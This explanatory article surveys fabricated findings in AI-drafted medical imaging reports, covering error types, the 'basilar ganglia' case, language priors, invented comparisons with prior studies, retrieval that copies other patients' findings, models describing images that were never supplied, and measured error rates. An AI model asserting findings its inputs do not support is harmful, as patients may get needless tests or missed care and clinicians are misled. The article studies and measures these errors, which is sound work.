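# Fabricated findings in AI-drafted medical imaging reports and how well clinicians catch them

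## What is an AI-drafted imaging report, and what counts as a fabricated finding?

A medical imaging report is a radiologist's written account of an X-ray, CT scan or other examination. The doctor who ordered the examination often acts on the report rather than on the images, so an error in the text can do as much harm as an error in reading the images. Until recently, people wrote every report. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now draft a report from the image for a radiologist to edit and sign. Some of these AI drafts describe things that the image does not show. Much of the literature calls such statements hallucinations, but researchers use that word for several different errors. "Fabricated finding" is a narrower term, though exactly what it covers is also debatable.

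### From request to signature

An imaging report starts with a request from the referring doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a guideline for its members, calls for the request to include the patient's signs and symptoms and suggests adding a specific question for the radiologist to answer. Once the hospital has taken the images, the radiologist views them in reporting software, reads the clinical history and usually dictates the text. The radiologist also looks at prior studies (earlier examinations of the same patient) because an old image can show whether a shadow is new.

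*How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a guide for patients, lists the parts of a report in their conventional order: the type of examination, the reason for it, any prior studies used for comparison, the technique, the "findings" and the "impression". The findings describe each area of the body in turn, including normal areas. The impression summarizes what matters most, with possible causes and any recommended follow-up. Much of an ordinary chest report therefore consists of statements that something is absent (no fluid, no fracture), and a draft can err as easily by denying an abnormality that is present as by asserting one that is not.

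The radiologist then proofreads and signs the text, which makes it the final report. In urgent cases a preliminary report may go out first. Radiologists already had to proofread their reports before generative AI. In its *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), the Canadian Association of Radiologists warned that voice recognition systems "are not foolproof" and told departments to have ways of catching errors that the software introduced. Remembering what they just dictated helps radiologists catch those errors, but they can check an AI draft only against the image.

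### Where the AI draft comes in

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe how a 12-hospital system in Illinois used AI to draft X-ray reports. When a technologist finished taking an X-ray, a server collected the new images, one earlier study for comparison, the reason for the examination and details such as the name of the radiologist who would read it. The model produced a draft in a median of three seconds. Radiologists could open the draft by choosing a template in their usual reporting software, then check and edit the text instead of dictating from scratch. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior doctor correcting a trainee's report.

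Other arrangements are cruder. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a model that ran on a separate computer in China and sent its report back over the local network, for radiologists to copy and paste into their own system and then edit. Either way the work changes in kind. Louis Blankemeier, whose company Cognita develops such a tool, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that the radiologist goes from dictating a report to checking and editing one, and that the length of some reports makes this "a very challenging problem". (In June 2026, when Palmer wrote, the US regulator had authorised no such tool, and American practices were using them in research studies.)

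Most earlier AI in radiology left the report to the radiologist. Detection tools look for one or a few abnormalities and mark where they are, and triage tools move suspicious examinations up the queue. These tools also produce false positives, and Curtis Langlotz of Stanford complains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that sorting the true detections from the false can slow radiologists down. But a false positive enters the report only if the radiologist writes it in, whereas a false statement in an AI draft is already there and stays unless the radiologist removes it.

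A third family of tools works from the radiologist's text and does not process the image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, covers language models that rearrange free-text findings into a structured report or draft an impression from them. These tools can also add something false, but the radiologist can catch it by comparing the output with the findings he or she just wrote, whereas checking an image-to-text draft means reading the image again.

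### Kinds of error

A fabricated finding is a statement that an abnormality, device, measurement or change is present when the images and records supplied do not support it, even if the statement happens to be true. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), Google's paper on its Med-Gemini family of medical models, gives an example. One chest X-ray draft correctly described over-inflated lungs but added an "increased ap diameter", meaning a chest that is deep from front to back. The patient had signs of chronic obstructive lung disease and may well have had a deep chest. The radiologist who reviewed the draft still called the phrase a hallucination, because doctors usually judge that depth on a side view and the model worked from frontal views.

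Other errors need separate names. Suppose that a 71-year-old woman has a cough and a fever. Her chest X-ray, a single frontal view with no earlier study on file, shows pneumonia at the base of the right lung, a small left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a broken left rib. A poor draft might contain any of these lines:

| Error | Line in the invented draft | What the image and records contain |
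|---|---|---|
| Fabricated finding | "Small right pneumothorax." | No air between the lung and the chest wall |
| Omission | "The bones are unremarkable." | A broken left rib |
| Misread abnormality | "Partial collapse of the right lung base." | Pneumonia in that place |
| Wrong side | "Small right pleural effusion." | The effusion is on the left |
| Wrong size | "Large left pleural effusion." | The effusion is small |
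| Invented comparison | "Left effusion, unchanged from the prior study." | No prior study |

Researchers who score drafts use similar lists. *FineRadScore* (2024) has six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that is not in the human-written reference report, and a missing comparison that should have described a change. *CRIMSON* (2026) first matches the draft's findings to those in the reference report and counts any draft finding without a match as false. A matched finding can still have errors in attributes such as side, severity, measurement or certainty, but these lower the score only if they could alter the patient's care. For example, the score drops if the draft says "large" instead of "small", but not if it says "tiny".

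An invented comparison counts as a fabricated finding because nothing supplied to the model could support a claim about change, even though the effusion itself may be real. It is also the easiest kind to prove, because nobody has to interpret an image to establish that no prior study existed. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) treated it as a separate research problem. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured it first because it is easy to prove, and found it in 43.0% of one early model's reports. *FineRadScore* groups it with errors that would not change management, as long as the rest of the statement is correct. That seems too lenient for some findings. A new lung nodule may call for a CT scan, and a reader who believes the nodule is "unchanged" may not follow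 it up.

### Fabricating or misreading?

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. One scorer could count the line with the wrong side as a single error, a real effusion in the wrong location, while another could just as fairly count two errors, a fabricated effusion on the right and an omitted one on the left. The line about a collapsed lung base is also ambiguous, because the model may have detected a real shadow and misnamed it, or it may have produced a common phrase that had little to do with the shadow. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, a review, points out that errors can enter either when the model analyses the image or when it generates the text. The finished sentence looks the same in both cases, so the radiologist can't tell from it where the error arose.

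Published definitions of "hallucination" and "illusion" vary. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) discuss AI that generates or cleans up images rather than reports in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. They use "hallucination" only for realistic abnormalities that the software has added, and they call a vanished lesion an "illusion", a misinterpretation of something that was there. *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, a review of text-only models, instead defines an illusion as the blending of two similar concepts. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated many drafting models, defines a hallucination in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* as the mention of something that the input did not include.

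*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines hallucination broadly, including misclassified disease, findings reported on the wrong side of the body and missed findings. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) also defines it broadly, with eight types of error that include omission, faulty reasoning and self-contradiction. The choice of definition has a large effect on the reported total. Wang and Li counted 44,888 errors across six models, of which about half were fabrications and 30% were omissions.

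The wide definition can be justified because an undrained effusion can harm a patient even if the error is technically an illusion. The narrow one is more useful for studying what a radiologist can catch. A reader can check a fabricated finding against the image because it is written in the report, whereas an omission leaves at most a general statement, such as that the bones are normal. The two errors therefore need different kinds of checking, and if they are counted together, readers can't tell which kind failed.

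### The "basilar ganglia" case

The best-known error of this sort comes from the same Med-Gemini paper. In an example head CT report, the model's text included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood, but no part of the brain is called the basilar ganglia. The term combines the names of the basal ganglia, which are structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Google had presented the line as a success, an abnormality that the radiologist's original report had missed.

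The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the error, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). That article brought the case to wide notice more than a year after the paper appeared. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, spotted the error and told Google. The company changed the term to "basal ganglia" in its blog post without saying so, and its staff told Moore that the original term was a typo. After Moore publicly criticised this, Google restored the model's original wording and added an explanation. In the corrected post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) describe "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and maintain that the report's meaning is unchanged. The paper still contained the error, without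 comment, when The Verge published its article.

If Google is right, the infarct was real and the model misnamed its location, so this was not a fabricated finding in the strict sense. But that depends on Google's reading of the scan. The original radiologist's report mentions no such infarct, and the draft's next sentence denies any infarction. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was a likelier explanation than a typo. The text alone is not enough to tell which it was. The case also shows a weakness in scoring drafts against a human report, because under the matching rule in *CRIMSON* the infarct would count as false even if it was real and the radiologist had overlooked it.

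Whatever the error should be called, the failure to catch it is hard to explain away. Many qualified readers missed the wrong word, which differed from the right one by a few letters and appeared in a paragraph of fluent, mostly routine text.

### What the errors can do

A fabricated finding can lead to tests or treatment for a condition the patient does not have. Wang and Li give the example of a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors may treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A pneumothorax fabricated on a normal X-ray could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. An omission can leave a patient without needed care, as in their example of an effusion that goes undrained for longer because the report leaves it out.

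A radiologist compared Med-Gemini's reports on 92 head and neck CT examinations with the originals. Among the cases where the original would have led to correct care and the AI report would not, roughly half of the errors were missed findings and the rest were hallucinations, including cysts and subdural haematomas (collections of blood between the brain and the skull). A fabricated finding can also affect later reports, because hospitals archive final reports and the next radiologist uses them for comparison. If a signed report includes a fabricated nodule, the next radiologist may report that the nodule has "resolved".

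### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test separates true cases from clean ones. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. A program flags 15 of those 20, so its sensitivity is 75%. It leaves 931 of the other 980 unflagged, so its specificity is 95%. The remaining 49 are false alarms, so fewer than one in four of the program's 64 flags is correct. When a condition is rare, even a test with high specificity can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

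Huang and colleagues used the text of AI drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed a call to the patient's doctors. They ran the system silently on 97,651 X-rays. It flagged 24 of the 33 pneumothoraces that met their criteria, a sensitivity of 72.7%, with a specificity of 99.9%.

A full draft report needs specificity of about that level for every finding it might mention. Suppose a model could report any of 50 abnormalities, with 99% specificity for each and independent errors. The chance of a normal X-ray getting no false findings would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly two in five normal patients would receive a draft with at least one fabricated abnormality. At 99.9% specificity, this falls to about one in twenty. Real errors cluster, so the actual figures would differ somewhat. Sensitivity and specificity also apply to whoever checks the draft, but the "true cases" are then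 the fabricated statements. A reviewer with high sensitivity removes most of them, and one with high specificity leaves the correct statements alone.

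## Why do these systems report things the image does not show?

A report generator predicts one word after another from the image and the text it already has. Radiology reports are so repetitive that a model can often guess the next word from the text alone and produce a convincing sentence using very little information from the image. Many fabricated findings seem to start this way. Gaps in the training data and extra text in the prompt add to the problem. The remedies researchers have tried so far reduce it but do not eliminate it.

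### How a generator writes

Most current generators consist mainly of an image encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one. The image encoder turns the X-ray into numerical vectors called visual features. The adapter reduces their number and converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, then receives the features along with the reason for the examination and an instruction to write the report. LLaVA, a general-purpose model whose design many later ones copy, similarly joins the image features to the words of the instruction and feeds the whole sequence to its language model (*Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation*, 2025).

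Some information is lost before the system starts writing. A hospital X-ray has several million pixels, but Banerjee and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224, so a hairline fracture may never reach the language model.

The language model then works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) calls this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole report is a product of many small predictions:

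p(report | image) = p(token 1 | image) × p(token 2 | image, token 1) × p(token 3 | image, tokens 1 and 2) × …

During training, the model receives an X-ray with the radiologist's report and learns to raise the probability of each token the radiologist wrote. It can improve a great deal just by learning what radiologists usually write. If a draft reads "There is a small left pleural", the next word is almost certainly "effusion", and a model could predict that without the image. The image mattered a few tokens earlier, when the model wrote "a" after "There is" and could have written "no". That choice determines whether the draft reports an effusion, but standard training gives it no more weight than any other token.

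Researchers call this knowledge of usual wording a language prior. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the sources of unsupported statements, together with weak grounding (a poor link between a statement and the part of the image that should support it). *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training rewards models for producing the right words in the easiest way, even if that means ignoring the image. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not trace it inside a model.

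### When the image counts for little

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 30% of training reports describe a pleural effusion. Before the model uses the image, the odds of an effusion are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how likely such an image is in a patient with an effusion divided by how likely it is in a patient without one. If the image is strong evidence against an effusion, the ratio might be 0.1, and the odds fall to 0.043, a probability of about 4%. A model that barely uses the same image might behave as though the ratio were 0.7. Its odds fall only to 0.3, a probability of about 23%.

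Whether the fabricated effusion appears in the report depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random in proportion to their probabilities, almost one in four such patients will have a fabricated effusion in their report. If it always takes the most likely token, 23% is too low to produce one. But the text already in the draft can raise the probability. Suppose the draft has mentioned an enlarged heart and congested lungs, and 70% of training reports with those phrases also describe an effusion. The model that barely uses the image now gives an effusion a 62% probability and includes it in the report. If the model used the image properly, the probability would be 19%.

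Researchers measure how much a model uses an image by replacing that image with another. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct, so a model that kept its answer was wrong. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) applied a similar test to a generator that received a patient's earlier report as well as the new scans. Its drafts scored 0.3837 for agreement with the radiologists' reports. But one patient's report scored 0.2471 against another's, so 64% of the drafts' score came from wording and findings that brain MRI reports tend to share. The earlier report contributed 26%, and the scans only 10%. A generator could therefore score nearly as well with the wrong patient's scans. However, these percentages are shares of the score, not of the findings, and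 the scans' 10% may include the one abnormality that matters.

A language prior can also hide findings. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) found that over a quarter of the reports from one CT generator were identical copies of a single template. In CLarGen, a system that determines the clinical content before writing the report, the most common report made up 1.8% of the total, though varied reports are not necessarily correct.

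Others add a second model to strengthen the image's influence. *CCD* (2025) uses a disease classifier's predictions to adjust the generator's output as it writes, without retraining it. *Visual Alignment* instead rewards the generator during training when a separate model can link its findings to the X-ray. In both cases, the second model's mistakes may carry over into the draft.

### How early words affect later ones

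In training, a generator always continues a radiologist's text, but when it drafts a report it continues its own, including any mistakes. Once a draft wrongly includes "enlarged heart", for example, the model predicts the text that usually follows that phrase. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar mention this mismatch between training and drafting as a known cause of false findings in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*.

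*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cheng and Subramanian compared a generator's performance on real and blank images while giving it more and more of the preceding report. The more text the model had, the less difference the real image made to its performance.

Yang and colleagues tried to stop one error from leading to others with a system called RadCarve. It first decides from the image which groups of chest regions need a statement, then writes about each group separately, so that an error about the heart cannot influence the wording about the lungs. When the researchers told each system which regions to describe, RadCarve scored 9.4% higher than the best competitor for factual agreement with the radiologist. It still made many errors in full reports, where only 56% of the labels that automated software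 extracted, such as "edema" or "pneumonia", matched the reference reports.

A less drastic approach makes the model work through the organs in the image first, then any abnormalities, then the conclusion. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, report that this "chain of medical thought" reduced the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation. But each step includes the answers from the previous ones, so an early mistake can still affect the rest.

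### Comparisons with studies the model never received

A radiologist who dictates "left effusion, unchanged" has usually looked at an earlier image, but training data often pair that sentence with the new image alone. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays widely used for training, and found words such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable" in 76.3% of them. The true share of reports with comparisons may be a little lower, because the search can also count phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describes the present state of the lungs. A model that learns from such reports will write comparisons even for patients who have no earlier images, as *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out.

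One remedy is to clean the training reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar trained software to delete words that referred to earlier studies, which cut the number of such keywords in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074. They retrained a generator on the cleaned reports, but its best score for similarity to expert-edited reports rose only from 0.2292 to 0.2351. Deleting words also cannot turn a sentence like "Heart size is stable" into a useful description of the current image, because the sentence does not indicate whether the heart is large.

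Banerjee and colleagues used a different kind of training, called direct preference optimization (DPO). They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite 19,806 reports without comparisons, and gave the generator both versions of each. The training minimises this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log(p(clean) / p₀(clean)) − log(p(original) / p₀(original)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives a report, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the clean version becomes more likely and the original less likely. Because the two versions often differ in only a few lines, the researchers also tried giving the unchanged lines half weight or no weight. As a control, they trained the model only to imitate the clean reports.

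| Further training | Lines per report that mention an earlier study | Reports with at least one such line | Reports with a major error (expert review of 33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Imitation of clean reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| DPO, full weight for unchanged lines | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| DPO, half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, no weight | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

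Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced mentions of earlier studies, but at least a fifth of the reports still contained one. The version that removed the most comparisons also had the most major errors, although the gap between 64% and 85% amounts to seven reports in a sample of 33.

In Banerjee and colleagues' study, the model that imitated "clean" reports may have kept referring to earlier studies because those reports still did. GPT-4 missed about 40% of these references during cleaning, which left roughly 1.17 such lines in each report, and the model then wrote 1.28 per report. The researchers conclude instead that better data alone cannot solve the problem, because imitating the clean reports made almost no difference.

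In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) emphasise another drawback of cleaning: a model that has never seen a comparison cannot make one when a real earlier study is available. They leave the model unchanged and intervene while it writes. They record its internal activity for pairs of reports on the same image, one with historical wording and one without. From the differences, they calculate a direction that represents historical wording, with a step meant to remove clinical content, and then push the model's activity away from that direction at every token. A hospital could switch this off whenever the patient has an earlier study. On MIMIC-CXR, a classifier's score for historical wording fell by a fifth, from 0.2373 to 0.1889, and the reduction reached 37.3% on collections not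 used for tuning. The method was less effective on LLaVA-Med, which receives the image only as a prefix to the text. This is a serious limitation because many generators share that design.

The simplest remedy is to give the model the earlier study, as the Illinois system does. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own product, includes a case in which the product correctly compared two chest X-rays and described a worsening right lung. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, did too. Claude Opus 4.7, also a general-purpose model, missed a large effusion and fabricated central venous catheters on both sides. This is a single case chosen by the developer, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a model can fabricate other findings even when it has a real earlier study for comparison.

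Giving a model an earlier report can make it rely less on the image. In the brain MRI experiment, the correct scans added 0.054 to the score when the generator had no earlier report and 0.039 when it had one. *ModaLens* (2026) found the same tendency in MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, across 3,199 chest X-ray cases. Swapping the image changed the model's answers less often when the prompt included a report. When the researchers blocked the model's access to the report from its early layers onward, the image regained influence. A fabricated finding in an archived report could therefore mislead the next radiologist and also carry over into the next AI draft.

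### Findings from other patients' reports

Some systems also give the model other patients' reports. Software searches an archive for X-rays that resemble the new one and adds their reports to the prompt as examples. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies. The model drafted each report three times: from the image alone, from the image plus the reports of the three most similar studies in a pool of 400, and from the image plus three deliberately mismatched reports. No patient was in both the pool and the test set.

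Similar reports from other patients doubled the model's clinical score from 0.201 to 0.402, on a scale that penalises both false and missed findings. But they also introduced findings from those patients into its drafts. In 76 of the 100 drafts, the model stated at least one finding that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's own reference report. With mismatched reports, this happened in 98 drafts and the clinical score dropped to 0.043.

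Three full reports mention many common findings, so some overlap would happen by chance. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only drafts with the reports the model would otherwise have received, and only 18% overlapped. The model also copied whole phrases. When the prompt included similar reports, 95% of drafts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", described a different patient.

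Healthy patients were especially at risk. The search software matched images mostly by anatomy and by how the technologist had taken them, so it returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays. A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped, since the fabrication rate was 84% among the quarter of studies with the closest matches. In a simulation, keeping only reports whose diagnoses roughly agreed with the patient's true ones removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the prompt and lost none of the useful ones. But a real system doesn't have the true diagnoses. When the researchers substituted the model's own image-only draft, the retrieved reports covered only 16% of the patient's real findings, down from 60%. They propose using a dedicated X-ray classifier instead but have not tested one.

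This was a small pilot study of an old general-purpose model that missed most real findings under every condition, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems. The copying is harder to dismiss, because long runs of identical words about another patient's surgery do not occur by chance.

### Reports on images that never arrived

A model that can write from text alone may do so even when there is no image. Asadi and colleagues at Stanford put together 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, but attached no pictures. They tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added instructions common in AI evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. They call this a mirage. They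 also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent treatment.

The same study casts doubt on high test scores. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10%, so the wording must reveal many of the answers. Asadi and colleagues argue that a correct answer doesn't prove a model used the image, though they don't claim that models never use images. For the same reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) has to infer whether a model used an image by comparing its answers with and without it.

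Specialised report generators also invent findings. When Yang and colleagues gave seven of them a completely black image, all seven produced text, and four described at least one abnormality as present or possible. One of the four, CURE, reported a "new left lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia", inventing both a finding and an earlier study. RadCarve wrote only that the heart and lungs had changed little since a previous examination. A failed image transfer in a hospital could have the same result.

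*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the problem to training that never teaches models what to answer when the image is missing or wrong. Its remedy is to train them to match questions with the right images, then to decline when the image is invalid. Across ten base models, this reduced the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18% and eliminated mirages on blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved genuine images of the right type that were not the ones in question. The models also began to refuse some valid images. For a hospital, the remaining mirages are the worse part of the problem, because ordinary software can detect a blank file, but an X-ray of the wrong patient looks like a valid file.

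### Does medical training help?

Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four that had specialised medical training, and found that the medical models hallucinated more. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Alshahrani and Behzad, who discuss the same gap, note that the two groups hardly differed in general accuracy (85.2% for general models and 88.7% for medical ones). They suggest that training on a narrow set of clinical texts strengthens a model's language prior, meaning its expectations about what such texts contain.

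That would fit how generators work, but the comparison can't establish it. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which were built on early Llama models, while the general group included much newer systems such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0. The difference may have more to do with the age and quality of the underlying models than with medical training. The tests also used text, such as exam questions and requests for the titles of medical articles, not images.

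The imaging studies don't settle the matter either. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, extra training on radiology reports improved the generator's clinical scores but left its invented comparisons about as common as before. The reports evidently taught it both some medicine and the habit of inventing comparisons. A fairer test would be to count one model's fabricated findings on a set of X-rays, fine-tune it on radiology reports and count again. Whichever side is right, Alshahrani and Behzad sensibly advise hospitals to ask the vendor of any model, medical or general, for its results on hallucination tests, because a model with a good accuracy score can still have a high rate of fabrication.

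## How often do AI drafts contain fabricated findings?

Published rates range from 0.3% to more than 95%. Models differ a great deal, but much of the range comes from differences in what researchers count as a fabrication. Some count only statements that nobody could make from a single X-ray, while others count any disagreement with a radiologist's report, including missed findings. The rate also depends on the choice of patients and the wording of the prompt.

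### Three ways to count

The most direct method is to show radiologists the image and the draft and ask them to mark whatever the image does not support. This is slow, so samples are small, and experts disagree about which errors matter. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports that the researchers had seeded with mistakes, all meant to be clinically significant. Of the 1,582 errors they marked, 57% were hallucinations, but they judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. They also missed or dismissed some of the seeded mistakes, marking an average of only 4.2 errors per reading in reports seeded with five to seven.

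A faster method uses software to compare the draft with the radiologist's original report. The software reduces both to a checklist of findings, such as "effusion" and "pneumothorax", and treats any finding that appears only in the draft as false. It can process thousands of drafts overnight, but it ignores anything missing from the checklist and doesn't check either report against the image.

Automatic scores turn the same comparison into one number. RadGraph F1 relies on software that picks out the clinical terms in both reports, labels each as present, absent or uncertain, links related terms and measures the overlap. GREEN uses a language model to match findings and count errors:

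GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

Both are easy to try by hand. Suppose the reference report for the 71-year-old woman from the earlier example reads: "Right basal pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. Left rib fracture." The AI draft reads: "Right basal pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax. No rib fracture."

The draft asserts three findings, two of them correct, and misses one of the three real findings. Precision (the share of asserted findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real findings that the draft includes) are both 2/3, so F1, which combines them, is 0.67. GREEN is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.50, if the missed fracture counts as significant. A simplified RadGraph F1 counts each clinical term once, with its label, and ignores the links. The reference has nine terms, the draft has ten, and eight agree, so the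 score is 2 × 8/(9 + 10), or 0.84.

Suppose another draft reads: "Infection at the right lung base. Trace of fluid in the left pleural space. Broken left rib." Everything in it is correct, but only four of its eleven terms (right, left, pleural and rib) match the reference.

| Score | Draft with the false pneumothorax | Correct draft in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated findings | 1 | 0 |
| Omissions | 1 | 0 |
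| F1 by finding | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GREEN, if the model recognises synonyms | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Simplified RadGraph F1 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The full RadGraph F1 would give somewhat different numbers, but it too depends on wording. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* includes a real case in which a clinician accepted a model's answer of "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck). The answer's RadGraph F1 was zero because the longer reference answer used none of the same terms. The developer chose its examples to promote its own scoring method, but other results also suggest that a report can be usable despite a low score. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) found a mean RadGraph F1 of only 0.251 for a model called RadVLM on 3,000 chest X-ray studies, which does not mean that three quarters of its statements were false. Google's paper on MedGemma, *An open vision-language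 model for diverse medical applications*, lists Microsoft's MAIRA-2 as the best of the specialised models, with a RadGraph F1 of just 34.6%, yet experts thought 81% of MedGemma's own reports would lead to the same or better decisions than the originals.

### When a true finding counts as false

Checking an AI draft against the radiologist's report assumes that the report is complete, but radiologists miss findings and leave out those they think unimportant. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) makes this assumption in its test of automatic scorers by defining a false finding as one that the reference report does not contain.

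The measured fabrication rate can depend heavily on what AI reports are checked against. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 478 emergency-department patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, so the CT could serve as an independent check. AIRead, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, reported a pleural effusion in 160 patients, while the radiologists' original X-ray reports mentioned an effusion in only 94. Judged against those reports, at least 66 of AIRead's effusions (41%) would count as fabrications, but CT confirmed all but 22 (14%). Because CT can reveal fluid that an X-ray does not show, a few of AIRead's correct findings may have been lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two rates.

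High rates based on a single reference report therefore call for caution. Measured this way, *CogRad* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, had a hallucination rate of about 44% on two public chest X-ray collections. One of the items most often counted as a hallucination was the label "no finding". Wrongly calling an X-ray normal is a serious error, but it is an omission rather than a fabricated finding.

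*RadRef* (2026) checks findings against the image instead of a reference report. A separate model estimates from the image how likely each finding is, and a finding asserted in the draft counts as false if that estimate is below one in four. Drafts are no longer penalised just because they include something the radiologist overlooked, but the count now depends on how accurately the separate model interprets X-rays.

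### Six models on 856 chest X-rays

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, May 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Of these X-rays, 153 were normal, 212 showed one abnormality, 241 showed two or three, and 250 showed four or more. Each model received three requests per image: to describe all findings, to answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes). This produced 15,408 outputs.

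The eight error categories are fabrication, omission, wrong location, wrong severity, faulty reasoning, generic template text, self-contradiction and invented detail. Keyword software checked every output for fabrications and omissions by comparing it with 12 labels that other software had extracted from the original reports. A Gemini model then checked the outputs of five of the six models for all eight kinds of error and rated each error from 1 (minor) to 3 (dangerous).

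| Model | Outputs with an error when asked to describe all findings | Outputs with an error on normal X-rays, all requests | Outputs with a severe error, all X-rays and requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP (2023) | 79.1% | 7.6% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | 81.7% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 83.2% | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| InternVL2 (2024) | 97.2% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 86.9% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
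| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 95.7% | 89.1% | 43.0% |

The first two columns of figures come from the keyword software. The column for normal X-rays is the most useful because a model cannot omit a finding from an X-ray that has none, so every error there is a fabrication, at least according to the labels. But a third of those outputs answered a request for a differential diagnosis, which encourages a model to name diseases. BiomedCLIP's low figure is also weak evidence about drafting, because the model picks labels from a list and writes no text.

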